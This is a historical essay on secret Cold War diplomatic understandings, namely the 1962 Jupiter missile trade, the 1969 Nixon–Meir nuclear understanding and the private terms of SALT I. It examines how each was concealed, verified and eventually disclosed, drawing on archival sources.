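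Dobrynin delivered the letter on 29 October. Robert Kennedy kept it overnight, consulted Rusk and Llewellyn Thompson, an adviser on Soviet affairs, and asked Dobrynin the next afternoon to take it back. According to the *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin* (1962), Robert Kennedy explained that nobody could tell when such letters might surface, and that this one could do "irreparable harm" to his political career. The president confirmed the understanding but would not put it in writing, even confidentially.

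Robert Kennedy therefore had to persuade Moscow to rely on his word. He pointed out that the president had orally promised earlier that year to withdraw some American troops from Thailand, and had kept that promise. He also said that Rusk and Thompson could vouch for the understanding. Dobrynin took the letter back before he had instructions, because he thought a flat refusal would only weaken the assurances he had just heard.

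Robert Kennedy's record of this fifteen-minute meeting, in the Office of the Attorney General's *Memorandum for the Secretary of State from the Attorney General* (1962), is almost the opposite. He wrote that he had called the letter misleading and had repeated that there could never be a deal about the Turkish bases, and that Dobrynin had agreed there was no arrangement. But he also wrote that he expected to work out a satisfactory resolution with the NATO allies "within the next four or five months", the same timetable that someone crossed out of his memorandum on the earlier meeting.

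Participants disagreed about how many Americans knew about the trade. Sorensen remembered six and Bundy nine. Burr and Nuti, in *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, accept the higher figure: the two Kennedys, Bundy, Rusk, Thompson, Sorensen, Robert McNamara (the secretary of defense), Roswell Gilpatric (his deputy) and George Ball of the State Department. Nobody told Vice President Lyndon Johnson or Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, even though Stevenson had taken the lead in proposing a trade.

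### Replacing the Jupiters

The United States took almost six months to remove the missiles because it needed the consent of two allies and could not tell them the real reason for its request. The cover story was that the Jupiters were obsolete and that submarines carrying Polaris missiles would patrol the Mediterranean in their place. Much of this was true. Nash (1997), in *The Other Missiles of October*, reports calculations used by the Joint Chiefs of Staff in which Polaris was 27% more reliable, 25% more accurate and twice as likely to survive a surprise attack. Bundy later called the official explanation accurate "if incomplete", and replacing the Jupiters would have been a reasonable policy without any bargain.

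At a planning meeting on 3 January 1963, officials agreed to speak of replacing the Jupiters and to avoid the word "withdrawal". They also decided to leave a deadline of 1 April out of their messages to Rome and Ankara. Seymour Weiss of the State Department, who believed that his superiors had rejected a trade, feared that a date would make people suspect one. Two days later, however, McNamara wrote to the Italian and Turkish defence ministers that the Polaris force would be on station by 1 April.

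Robert Kennedy had secretly promised to remove only the 15 missiles in Turkey. But withdrawing those alone would have stood out, and American officials hoped that Italy's agreement to give up its missiles would put pressure on the Turks. The effort to disguise the promise helped to remove the 30 missiles in Italy as well, for a total of 45.

The Italian prime minister, Amintore Fanfani, had reason to agree because his government depended on the Socialists, who opposed nuclear deployments. But he worried that the right would accuse him of weakness. In Washington on 16 and 17 January, he accepted the exchange on condition that the submarines would not be based in Italy. When he asked whether there had been a trade with the Soviet Union, Kennedy and McNamara both told him there had not.

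Few people in Rome believed that. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, met Italian leaders that month and reported to the American embassy that "almost everyone" suspected an agreement with the Russians. Some cited the April deadline as a clue. President Antonio Segni was annoyed that three months had passed before his government heard of the decision. When Kissinger's findings reached Washington, Rusk had a colleague remind American embassies in Europe that Kissinger held no official position and that they should not help him meet senior officials.

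Turkey was harder to persuade. Its defence minister, İlhami Sancar, told McNamara that losing the missiles would leave the country in a condition of "aloneness". The Turks wanted their own sailors on the Polaris submarines. Washington refused and instead offered early delivery of F-104G fighter-bombers, with the date depending on progress towards dismantling the Jupiters. On 23 January Turkey announced that the missiles would go, but Feridun Erkin, the foreign minister, warned the American ambassador that the armed forces had the final word. He also spoke of a general uneasiness that things affecting Turkey might be happening without anyone telling it.

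In a second instalment, Burr and Nuti (2023) report that the Kennedy administration was planning to cut military aid to Turkey to $120 million. An American official warned that the Turkish military would see this as a "sudden and catastrophic decline". In March General Robert Wood flew to Ankara with permission to discuss equipment worth up to $150 million for the coming year. He also accepted a Turkish request for a Polaris submarine to visit the port of Izmir. An official who went with him reported that the Turkish military would no longer stall. The extra aircraft for Turkey delayed Taiwan's aircraft by six months.

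The other NATO allies had little say in the withdrawal. Most members of the alliance's council learned of it from the press. Nash found that the White House wanted the council's "endorsement" but avoided asking for its "approval", and that in February the council decided there was no longer anything to approve.

Dismantling of the Jupiters began in Italy on 1 April and in Turkey on 15 April, while the submarine was visiting Izmir. In a handwritten *Note from Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* (1963), dated 25 April, McNamara reported that the last Jupiter in Turkey "came down yesterday", about a month later than Robert Kennedy's upper estimate. The air force carried out the work without knowing about the bargain. McNamara had put John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, in charge and told him not to ask why, because he would not get an answer.

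### How each side checked the other

Kennedy's public terms called for UN supervision in Cuba, but neither superpower could arrange it. Khrushchev had written on 26 October that he was not speaking for Fidel Castro, and on 27 October he made inspection depend on Cuban permission, which Castro refused to give. The United States relied instead on its own aircraft and ships. The State Department's list of records includes discussions of inspection at sea on 29 October and a report on 31 October of photographic evidence that missiles in Cuba were moving. As Soviet freighters left, American crews came close enough to count the missiles on deck.

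This was good evidence about missiles but poorer evidence about warheads, and it could not rule out weapons hidden on the island. It also left the American half of the public bargain unclear, because Kennedy had offered to give assurances against invasion only after UN arrangements were in place. Years later, when someone in the US government asked for the precise language of the "understandings" on Cuba, the official who replied had to copy out passages from the 1962 letters. The State Department has since published that reply.

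The American withdrawal was easier to verify than the Soviet one. The secret deal dropped the UN inspections in Turkey that the Soviet Union had proposed on 27 October, but the Turkish government announced the removal, and the missiles left their bases by truck. American officials wanted to avoid comparisons with the Soviet withdrawal, so in March they told their embassies not to help photographers at the launch sites. They also advised the Italians and Turks not to stop anyone from photographing the trucks, because secrecy would attract more attention.

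Soviet checking relied heavily on the removal of the whole missile. Nash mentions that Senator Richard Russell suggested secretly taking the warheads home and leaving the Jupiters standing with dummies on top. This would have removed the missiles' nuclear threat to the Soviet Union, but Soviet observers could not have known it.

### Denials, and the attack on Stevenson

Kennedy began denying the trade within hours of Khrushchev's broadcast. His taping system recorded his calls to the three living former presidents, and the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022) quotes the recordings. He told Dwight Eisenhower that "we couldn't get into that deal" on Turkey. He told Harry Truman that he had rejected the trade, and Herbert Hoover that the Soviets had returned to a more reasonable position.

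The administration also concealed the trade from Congress. On 25 January 1963 Rusk told a Senate subcommittee that the removal of the Jupiters was unconnected to the end of the crisis and was part of a programme to modernise NATO's forces. McNamara also denied a deal. Senator John Stennis was convinced there had been one, and Senator Barry Goldwater asked on the Senate floor whether the removals were part of a deal "involving Cuba and disarmament plans". Curtis LeMay, the air force chief of staff, hinted in testimony that something besides modernisation lay behind the decision. None of the three had proof, and most legislators accepted the official explanation.

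Bundy later argued that the denials were usually true "in the narrowest sense". That defence works for a statement that the United States had refused Khrushchev's public demand, since it had, but not for Rusk's claim that the two withdrawals were unconnected, because Rusk himself had proposed connecting them.

The denials also depended on presenting someone else as the supporter of a trade. In early December 1962 the *Saturday Evening Post* published an inside account of the crisis by Stewart Alsop and Charles Bartlett, a close friend of the president. They presented the outcome as a contest of nerve in which the Soviets had "blinked". Adlai Stevenson had proposed trading bases, and they quoted an unnamed official who said that "Adlai wanted a Munich", a reference to the 1938 agreement that had appeased Hitler. Kennedy asked an aide, Arthur Schlesinger, to assure Stevenson that the president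 had never talked to Bartlett or any other reporter about the crisis.

Evidence assembled by the National Security Archive indicates that this was false. The historian Gregg Herken concluded that Kennedy had annotated a draft of the article and pencilled in the line about Munich himself. Herken relied on interviews with Alsop's family and on letters in which Alsop told his editor that Kennedy's part must stay secret. Alsop had returned the annotated pages to Kennedy and wrote that they had since been "reduced to ashes", so the claim rests on the word of Alsop and his family. Foreign Policy's *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson* (2022) quotes Kennedy's note to Stevenson, in which he regretted the "unfortunate fuss" but did not apologise.

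### How the secret came out

The secret leaked out over two decades. *Thirteen Days* revealed in 1969 that Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin had at least discussed the Jupiters. In 1970 İsmet İnönü, who had led Turkey's government during the crisis, told the Turkish parliament that his government had learned in 1963 of a deal between Washington and Moscow. How it learned this is still unclear. In 1971 the political scientist Graham Allison inferred a trade from Robert Kennedy's account. In the second volume of his memoirs, published in the West in 1974, Khrushchev stated flatly that President Kennedy had promised to remove missiles from Turkey and Italy in exchange.

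American historians then found evidence in newly declassified papers that supported accounts of a missile trade. Bernstein, in *Cuban Missile Crisis Trading the Jupiters in Turkey*, concluded that President Kennedy had privately given "a hedged promise". Surviving officials still insisted that Robert Kennedy had passed on only an informal assurance. Bundy described the oral message in his 1988 book and said that the nine men who knew of it had told nobody else.

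The first authoritative American admission of a deal came at a conference in Moscow in January 1989. Dobrynin complained that *Thirteen Days* did not do justice to what Robert Kennedy had told him. Sorensen replied, in what he called a confession, that the diary on which the book was based had been "very explicit" about the deal, and that he had cut the passage because the trade was still secret even on the American side. Khrushchev's returned letter appeared in print in 1992, and Dobrynin's cable of 27 October in English in 1994.

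By then exposure could do little harm to those who had made the bargain. Both Kennedys and Khrushchev were dead, and the Jupiters had been gone for a quarter of a century. Turkey's trust may have suffered sooner. Criss, in *Strategic Nuclear Missiles in Turkey*, argues that the crisis damaged American relations with Turkey, and Soviet relations with Cuba, over future security commitments. Nash finds no serious rift between Washington and Ankara in 1963. Both may be right, since Turkish leaders could have accepted the aid while still doubting American commitments.

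### Whether the settlement needed a secret

Kennedy had a serious diplomatic reason for hiding the trade. On 27 October Raymond Hare, the American ambassador in Ankara, advised that there was a good case for exchanging the missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba. But he warned that the United States would lose a great deal if the Turks came to think it had traded away their interests to appease an enemy. Kennedy also had no time to consult them, because he wanted Khrushchev's answer the next day. Winning over the Turkish generals took until March. Keeping the promise secret let Kennedy settle with Khrushchev first and ask for Turkish consent afterwards.

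The Kennedys also had personal reasons to keep the trade secret. Congressional elections were ten days away, and Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that he feared for his own career. The president had publicly demanded a Soviet retreat, so an open trade would also have hurt him politically by showing that he had made a concession. These motives and the concern for NATO all favored secrecy, and nobody can now say how much each contributed.

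The reactions of 1963 don't settle whether disclosing the trade would have done serious harm. Most American newspaper editorials welcomed or accepted the removal of the Jupiters. French commentators accused Washington of bargaining away its allies' security, but transatlantic relations hardly suffered. However, the editorial writers were judging a switch to better missiles, announced three months after the danger had passed. They might have judged an exchange made under Soviet pressure much more harshly. The Italian case is stronger evidence that disclosure would have done little harm, because leaders in Rome suspected the truth and cooperated anyway. Even so, an allied government can live with a suspicion more easily than with an admission, which its domestic opposition can use against it.

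The Turkish promise's contribution to Khrushchev's decision is also uncertain. Lebow and Stein think it gave him a positive reason to withdraw and made retreat less painful. Khrushchev wrote on 28 October that he had taken it into account, but he wanted the term on paper, which gave him a strong reason to say so after the fact. Bernstein points out that the American documents do not show what Kennedy would have done if Khrushchev had refused. The evidence suggests that secrecy made a quick settlement easier and politically safer for Kennedy, but nobody has shown that an open trade would have failed.

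Nash credits the trade, as its makers could not, with being the first agreement of the nuclear arms race under which both sides dismantled some of their working delivery systems. He also describes its drawbacks, including the deception of allies, Congress and the public, and the use of a small ally's defences to make a large one safer. He judges the job tidy but "not exactly clean".

### What silence cost Khrushchev

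Khrushchev had publicly asked for both sides to remove their missiles. He got roughly that, but the world saw him withdraw his in return for a promise not to invade Cuba. In his memoirs he called the American pledge to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey "symbolic", since they were already obsolete. If he thought so in 1962, most of the pledge's value to him lay in being able to show that he had won a concession from the United States, which the terms forbade him to do.

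Khrushchev's public silence about the missiles in Turkey did not lose him all the credit for the trade. Sorensen's account implies that the Americans expected him to tell the Presidium, which could remove him. It did so in October 1964, and his handling of Cuba was among the complaints. But his public silence is a poor explanation for his removal, because his colleagues could have known about Turkey and had other grievances. He probably lost more credit with audiences that knew only the public terms, above all foreign communists who thought he had surrendered.

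The American warning that disclosure would void the assurance lost its force in April 1963, when the last Jupiter came down. Moscow still kept the secret long afterward, perhaps partly because Soviet leaders valued the channel itself. When Dobrynin took back the letter, he advised his government to respect the president's wish for secrecy and to continue the confidential exchanges between the two leaders. Robert Kennedy had told him that his "solitary diplomacy" might be useful several more times.

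### Gelb's argument and the replies

The most ambitious claim about the cost of the secret is that it distorted American policy after the crisis. Leslie Gelb, a former Pentagon official who later led the Council on Foreign Relations, made this case in *The Myth That Screwed Up 50 Years of U.S. Foreign Policy* (2012). He described the central myth of the Cold War as the belief that military superiority and Kennedy's steely will had forced Khrushchev to give in, and argued that it led Americans to treat compromise as weakness. He told WNYC that in Vietnam, for example, officials held that "you couldn't compromise with the North Vietnamese". He thought that the true history might make it easier to deal flexibly with Iran and the Taliban. Gelb and Gwertzman, in *Lessons From the Cuban Missile Crisis*, argued that the myth made it harder for presidents to do what common sense dictated.

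The Nation's *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012) argues that disinformation from participants and friendly journalists, including the edited *Thirteen Days*, corrupted political science as well as public understanding of the crisis. That is plausible for the 1970s, when officials were still denying a deal, although Allison's 1971 inference shows that a careful reader could see past the editing.

Sestanovich (2012), in *Of Myths and Missiles*, found Gelb's reading bold but flawed, and remarked that the basic facts had long been known. This is a difficulty for Gelb's reading, because Sorensen confessed in 1989, before any American president had to decide whether to negotiate with the Taliban. If leaders still avoided compromise after they could read about the trade, secrecy was no longer the cause. They may have liked the old story because it suited their existing preference for toughness, or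 because their opponents would punish concessions whatever had happened in 1962.

According to the United States Institute of Peace, the military historian Eliot Cohen argued in the mid-1980s that hubris among Kennedy's and Johnson's aides after the crisis helped lead to disaster in Vietnam. But the false history of the crisis cannot have misled Bundy, McNamara and Rusk, who advised on the war, about the Jupiter exchange, because they were among the nine who knew about it and had helped to arrange it. Cohen also considered the missile crisis unrepresentative and a poor guide for later statesmen, and if he was right, the true story of a successful compromise is no safer a model than the false one.

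Gelb's argument fits Lyndon Johnson better than it fits the advisers. Johnson had heard Kennedy's advisers discuss a trade during the crisis, and had suggested telling the Turks that Polaris would protect them better. Nobody told him that Kennedy had made the trade. He took office in November 1963 believing the official account, and chose how to fight in Vietnam with the help of men who knew it was untrue. No direct evidence shows that the truth would have changed his decisions.

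## The American–Israeli understanding on nuclear weapons, 1969

The understanding that President Richard Nixon reached with Golda Meir, the Israeli prime minister, in September 1969 has no end date, and both governments still appear to follow it. As historians reconstruct it, Israel would neither test a nuclear weapon nor announce that it had one, and the United States would stop pressing it to give up its nuclear programme. The United States had taken no more than six months to carry out its earlier secret promise to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey. That removal was public and only the reason for it was secret, whereas in 1969 Israel promised to keep the weapons themselves out of sight.

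Neither government has published or confirmed these terms. Avner Cohen, a historian of Israel's nuclear programme, and William Burr of the National Security Archive pieced them together from declassified American papers in *Israel crosses the threshold* (2006).

### The visits to Dimona

Israel secretly began building a nuclear complex near Dimona, in the Negev desert, in 1958, with French help. American officials did not identify its purpose until December 1960. President Kennedy feared that if he could not restrain a small friendly state, he would have little hope of restraining West Germany. In April 1963 his administration asked for full-access visits twice a year. *JFK & Israel's Nuclear Program* (Brubeck, 1963), a State Department memorandum, reports that Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion agreed only to annual visits. *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and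 Burr, 2015) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency has never monitored Dimona. The American visits were therefore the only inspections by outsiders.

The visits gave false comfort. Cohen and Burr (2021) report in *How Israel Built a Nuclear Program Right Under the Americans' Noses* that the experts came away reassured in the mid-1960s. But after meeting Israeli officials in January 1965, Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, told American diplomats that Israel was already building nuclear weapons. According to the National Security Archive, Israel secretly assembled its first nuclear devices on the eve of the June 1967 war.

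The last visit took place in July 1969. The National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006), the document collection behind the article, includes the team's complaint that Israeli restrictions had prevented a "full examination". Team members also blamed Washington, which they thought was unwilling to back a real inspection where they could ask direct questions.

### What it meant to "introduce" a weapon

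The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, offered a stronger check. States without nuclear weapons would promise not to make or acquire them and accept international inspection. That November Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defense, tried to make Israel's signature a condition of selling it F-4 Phantom jets. He negotiated with Yitzhak Rabin, the Israeli ambassador and a future prime minister.

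Israel had promised since 1965 not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. Warnke took this to mean that Israel would not possess the physical components of a weapon. Rabin argued that a state introduced a weapon only by testing it or publicly acknowledging it. Warnke later told Cohen that this argument made him realise Israel already had the bomb.

President Johnson told Warnke to stop pressing the issue, and each government kept its own definition in the letters that concluded the sale. The American letter defined introduction as "physical possession and control" and allowed the United States to cancel the sale of the Phantom jets if Israel introduced nuclear weapons. Nixon inherited both a legal ground for cancelling the sale and strong signs that Israel had met the American definition.

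Nixon was not inclined to use it. In February 1969 he decided to ratify the treaty but forbade officials to press other countries to join. In April Kissinger, now his national security adviser, ordered a secret study of the Israeli programme, known as NSSM 40, and excluded the government's arms control agency and the Atomic Energy Commission, which conducted the Dimona visits.

The departments that took part agreed that Israel should sign the treaty and stop short of building weapons, but disagreed about whether to threaten to withhold the jets. The State Department argued that threatening to cut off conventional arms could push Israel towards nuclear ones, and that Washington would struggle to justify the threat while Arab states were threatening Israel. The Defense Department thought a threat could win assurances, and put the chance of avoiding a public confrontation at perhaps 75%. In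 a memorandum that Burr and Cohen (2014) published, David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, warned that doing nothing "would involve us in a conspiracy with Israel".

According to the Nixon Foundation's summary, Kissinger saw a problem with the threat. Washington had to be prepared to withhold something Israel needed, or Israel would not take American demands seriously. But if Israel publicised the dispute, the administration would have to deliver the jets or explain why it was holding them back, which would reveal the Israeli weapons.

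Kissinger described a fallback in his *Memorandum from Henry Kissinger to President Nixon, 'Israeli Nuclear Program'* (1969), dated 19 July. He reasoned that the United States could not control the programme and might not want to try, so the one objective it might achieve with the Israelis was "to persuade them to keep what they have secret". He also listed the objections: the United States would be accepting "complicity" in Israel's weapons and creating "an indefensible record", and Israel could still reveal indirectly what it had.

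Cohen and Burr were unsure whether Nixon ever received this paper. *The Rogers Plan*, an official State Department publication, says he approved a memorandum of that date giving guidance for talks with Rabin. That does not prove he had already chosen the fallback, but he had ruled out the threat. Kissinger told colleagues in mid-July that the president was "leery" of using the Phantoms as leverage.

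On 29 July Packard and Elliot Richardson, the under secretary of state, asked Rabin whether Israel would sign the treaty. They also asked for assurances that non-introduction meant non-possession, and that Israel would not produce or deploy its Jericho missile. Rabin answered none of these requests. A month later he said the subject was difficult for his government before an election, and left it for Meir to discuss with Nixon.

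### The meeting of 26 September

Nixon and Meir talked alone in the Oval Office while Kissinger met Rabin and the secretary of state elsewhere. Nixon later told the American ambassador to Israel that he had dictated a record. When officials asked to see it in December, Kissinger wrote on the request that he had "never seen" it. Burr and Cohen know of no record in either country's archives of what the two leaders agreed. Meir refused to quote the conversation, and Rabin's memoirs describe the understandings as informal and unrecorded. Historians therefore infer the agreement from what officials wrote and did afterwards.

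| Supposed term or admission | Later evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Israel will not test or visibly introduce weapons | Kissinger's account of what Nixon told Meir | Second-hand, and records the request but not her answer |
| Israel will not deploy missiles for at least three years | Rabin's formal answer on 15 October | Documented |
| Washington will stop pressing Israel to sign the treaty | Rabin's message of February 1970 and American conduct afterwards | Inferred |
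| The Dimona visits will end | No visit after July 1969 | Inferred; the White House apparently decided later |
| Meir admits that Israel can build the bomb | Nixon's remark in 1992 that he had known Israel had it | Informed guess by Cohen and Burr |

Rabin's answers after the meeting show how much the two sides left vague. Early in October he told Kissinger that Israel would "not become a nuclear power". Kissinger asked how a country could become a nuclear power without possessing nuclear weapons, and Rabin replied only that his government preferred its own wording. A week later he gave Richardson a formal definition of introduction as "the transformation from a non-nuclear weapon country into a nuclear weapon country" (Richardson 1969, in *Israel's Nuclear Program*). Rabin added that this followed the language of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

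Israel's answer was a weak assurance because it borrowed the Non-Proliferation Treaty's definition of a non-nuclear state. The treaty counts as nuclear-weapon states only those that exploded a device before 1967, so a country with untested bombs in storage is still non-nuclear. Non-nuclear members promise not to build weapons, but Israel had not joined the treaty and was not bound by that promise. Kissinger nevertheless advised Nixon to treat the answer as a private commitment to the treaty's central obligation, partly because this would put "a rationale for standing down" in the administration's internal files.

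On 23 February 1970 Rabin told Kissinger that, in light of Meir's conversation with Nixon, Israel had "no intention to sign the NPT". He also asked Washington not to link the treaty to arms sales. Kissinger promised only to pass the message on. Officials outside the small circle did not know the policy had changed, and that June a member of the State Department's Israel desk was still trying to arrange another visit to Dimona.

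This record fits either an exchange of promises on 26 September or a looser conversation that both governments came to treat as a bargain because it suited them. Cohen and Burr think the understanding was "tentative" at first and hardened over time.

### What the United States could check

Rabin's definition of introduction was far easier to monitor than Warnke's. Other states can detect the light, shock waves and radioactive debris from a nuclear test, and a declaration is public. Warheads in a bunker produce no comparable signal. In June 1969 the CIA's representative told the group running the study that Israel would have 25 to 30 missiles by the end of 1970, 10 of them reportedly with nuclear warheads. Yet in September some American analysts still doubted that Israel had assembled a complete weapon. Decades later there were still only outside estimates of the arsenal's size, such as the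 80 warheads given in the National Security Archive's *Don't Like That Israel Has the Bomb?* (2014).

The understanding therefore limited what Israel could show but set no known limit on how many weapons it could build. A ban on testing makes it harder to develop advanced designs with confidence, but a state can build simpler bombs without testing them.

Even the ban on testing may have been harder to police than it looked. On 22 September 1979 an American Vela satellite, designed to spot nuclear explosions, recorded a double flash like that of a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. It appeared to come from somewhere in a vast area that included the South Atlantic and the Indian Ocean. Some suspected that Israel had tested a weapon, possibly with South African help.

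That October, a panel of scientists sponsored by the CIA concluded that the flash was probably a nuclear test, according to a report published in *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (Burr and Cohen, 2016). A larger White House panel, led by Jack Ruina of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, judged a test unlikely and suggested that a small meteoroid might have struck the satellite. The History News Network quotes a senior intelligence official who in 1980 dismissed the White House study as a "whitewash" influenced by "political considerations".

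The US Director of Central Intelligence prepared the *Interagency Intelligence Memorandum* of December 1979 on the assumption, requested by the National Security Council, that an explosion had occurred, so it adds little support for a test, though it is sometimes cited that way. It considered Israel, South Africa, India and Pakistan as suspects, along with a joint Israeli–South African test. President Carter's diary is stronger evidence. On 27 February 1980, he recorded a growing belief among American scientists that the Israelis "did indeed conduct a nuclear test explosion", according to the Wilson Center's *Revisiting the 1979 Vela Mystery*. Weiss (2015), in *Flash from the past*, calls the scientific and circumstantial evidence for a test compelling but notes that much of it is still classified.

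The evidence for an explosion looks stronger than the evidence for who caused it. The satellite detected something within seconds, but a government also has to be able and willing to attribute a breach to someone. Carter's administration had reason to be reluctant, because under the Glenn amendment of 1977 a finding that Israel had tested could have triggered a cut-off of American aid. That does not show that the Ruina panel bent its conclusions, since a single ambiguous signal was a fair reason for caution. If Israel did test, the understanding survived a breach of the promise that was supposed to be easiest to check.

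### Silence, renewal and disclosure

Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, a policy known as nuclear ambiguity or opacity. Cohen and Burr find that governments of the left and right have kept to it, and that Israel avoided any public display of its nuclear capability even in the worst days of the 1973 war. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert came close to breaking this policy in a German television interview in December 2006, when he appeared to count Israel among the nuclear powers.

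The American government keeps silent too. In 1975 a congressman asked the State Department what it knew. The CIA was willing to say it believed Israel had produced nuclear weapons, but State Department officials refused to say so even in a classified answer, because they feared that a leaked statement "would have the effect of fact". Journalists met similar resistance in Israel. In February 1980 the CBS correspondent Dan Raviv filed a report from Rome, to avoid the Israeli military censor, that the Vela flash was an Israeli test. He lost his press credentials, according to Ynetnews' *Carter administration covered up clandestine Israeli nuclear test*.

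Later presidents reportedly put part of the American side of the understanding in writing. In 2018 the journalist Adam Entous reported in *The New Yorker* that Bill Clinton, George W. Bush, Barack Obama and Donald Trump had each signed a secret letter that Israeli officials read as a promise not to press Israel to give up its nuclear weapons. Neither government has published the letters, so it is unknown how they are worded or how far they repeat what Nixon said.

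Cohen described the understanding in his 1998 book *Israel and the Bomb*. He and Burr published some thirty documents in 2006, when the title of NSSM 40 was still officially classified. They published the text of that study order in 2014, after a long declassification appeal. The intelligence that had alarmed the Pentagon is still secret. These disclosures did not end the arrangement, because the promise binds only the two governments, and their officials can still decline to comment.

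### The costs, and the argument for silence

Cohen and Burr argue that the arrangement exposes the United States to charges of a double standard, since Washington urges other countries to obey a treaty it helped Israel avoid. They contrast the arrangement with the nuclear deal the United States was negotiating with India in 2006, which they thought problematic but at least open. They also argue that governments cannot properly discuss a nuclear-free Middle East while one of them will not say what it has, and that Israeli citizens cannot hold their leaders to account for a programme their government does not officially acknowledge.

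The understanding has also caused problems for American officials. They cannot say publicly what their intelligence agencies believe, and those who were not told about the understanding spent months pursuing a policy that the president had dropped. The understanding predates the 1972 law on reporting agreements to Congress. No administration has made the finding that would trigger the aid restrictions Congress passed later that decade, so they have never been clearly tested against Israel.

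Kissinger made the main argument on the other side in July 1969, when he wrote that public knowledge of Israeli weapons was "almost as dangerous as possession itself". He reasoned that an open Israeli bomb could lead Moscow to offer the Arab states nuclear protection, while a hidden one would put less pressure on them to respond. This is plausible for Arab leaders worried about public opinion, who could more easily ignore a rumour than an announcement, but less so for their generals, who had to plan for the weapons whether or not Israel admitted to them. The later record is mixed. Egypt ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1981, but Iraq and Libya both tried to build nuclear weapons, and all three had other reasons for their choices.

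The argument also assumes that Nixon's only realistic alternative was an open Israeli arsenal. Packard and his colleagues thought that threatening to withhold the Phantoms could produce a real limit, but Nixon never made the threat. Even so, if Israel had assembled its first devices two years earlier, as the Archive now believes, it would have had to dismantle them to keep a promise of non-possession. The restricted visits to Dimona could not have shown whether it had done so.

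## The undisclosed terms of the first strategic arms agreements, 1972–1974

On 26 May 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow, known together as SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks that produced them. Unlike the understanding with Israel, these agreements were published. But the two governments also agreed privately on two points: a clarification about old Soviet submarines, and an American assurance not to use the full number of missiles that the published text allowed. Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State, made both public in June 1974, days before Nixon left for another summit in Moscow.

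### What the two governments published

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited each country to two missile defence sites, one protecting its capital and the other a field of intercontinental missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each. The Interim Agreement, which was to last five years, covered offensive missiles. Its text, reprinted by the National Academies, barred both sides from starting new fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. A country could still add submarine missiles if it retired older launchers in exchange, within limits set by a protocol.

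| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine launchers allowed before any replacement | 656 | 740 |
| Most submarine launchers allowed | 710 | 950 |
| Most modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |
| Older launchers to retire in order to reach the maximum | 54 | 210 |

The 54 American missiles were Titan IIs in silos, and almost all of the 210 Soviet missiles were early land-based types, the SS-7 and SS-8. Washington accepted lower ceilings because it was ahead in areas that SALT I did not limit. The OSD Historical Office, which writes the Pentagon's official history, notes that the United States had more warheads, more accurate delivery vehicles and the technology to put several separately aimed warheads on one missile.

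The figures were public because the Americans published them. In later talks, Brezhnev told Kissinger that the Soviet side had not published them, according to a *Memorandum of Conversation* from the State Department's Office of the Historian.

The Senate approved the treaty in August 1972. The Interim Agreement was not a treaty, but the 1961 law on disarmament required Congress to authorise it. Both houses did so in September, about two months after the private clarification.

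### Two sets of negotiators

The official talks opened in Helsinki in November 1969 and then alternated between Helsinki and Vienna. Gerard Smith, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, led the American delegation. In January 1971, according to *Nixon and Arms Control* (University of Virginia Press), the White House opened a back channel without telling senior officials. Kissinger used it to negotiate with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador who had received Robert Kennedy's assurance in 1962.

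The back channel broke a deadlock, and in May 1971 the two governments announced that they would negotiate limits on defensive and offensive weapons together. But a *Paper Prepared by the National Security Council Staff* acknowledged that this left the scope of the offensive limits open. Kissinger had signalled to Dobrynin that the United States would probably want to include submarine missiles, while the Soviets emphasised a freeze on land-based ones.

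A freeze on submarines was awkward for Moscow because it was building them quickly and the United States was not. According to an *Editorial Note* in the State Department's documentary series, Dobrynin told Kissinger in February 1972 that a freeze would be hard to explain at home because it would look like a way to stop the Soviet programme while the Americans prepared a new submarine.

By May 1972, Smith was learning about his own negotiation from the White House. On 17 May, Kissinger wired him the text of two instructions that Moscow had just sent to the Soviet delegation and that Dobrynin had passed on. The instructions used 48 modern submarines, in service or under construction, as the Soviet starting point. Four days later, in a *Backchannel Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* (1972), Kissinger told Smith that 48 was too high and that the real number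 was 41 to 43. He said that "for Congressional reasons" the Soviets had to retire some older submarines as they built up to 62.

The starting point mattered because the Soviets had to scrap old launchers only for missiles above it. Forty-eight submarines with 16 missiles each would carry 768. Starting from 768 instead of 740 would let the Soviets reach 950 missiles by retiring 182 older launchers instead of 210, a difference of 28.

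Kissinger bargained over the submarine and missile limits at the summit with little help from the specialists in Helsinki. In one session, recorded in a *Memorandum of Conversations*, he offered the Soviets several ways of counting, all of which came to 62 submarines and 950 missiles. On 25 May, the night before the signing, he telephoned Smith for advice about the G-class, which were old diesel-powered submarines. Smith began his reply, a *Backchannel Message From the Head of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Delegation* (1972), by warning that he was not "sufficiently clued in" to give firm advice.

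Smith calculated that the two sides were arguing over 60 old launchers on 20 diesel boats, plus 10 modern launchers on two test vessels. He advised Nixon to hold his position that night. If Nixon had to give way, Smith suggested leaving the diesel boats out of the freeze, provided the Soviets put no modern missiles on them and counted any modern replacements under the ceilings. He later sent another cable urging a harder line because he feared a clear "free ride" for the Soviets.

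Kissinger replied angrily. The 60 missiles had a range of only 300 to 700 miles, the submarines had to surface to fire them, and they made up less than 3% of the Soviet force. In return, he argued, the Soviets were accepting a ceiling and giving up 240 older launchers. He had the better argument on military value, but Smith was worried about how to explain the formula to people who had not been in the room.

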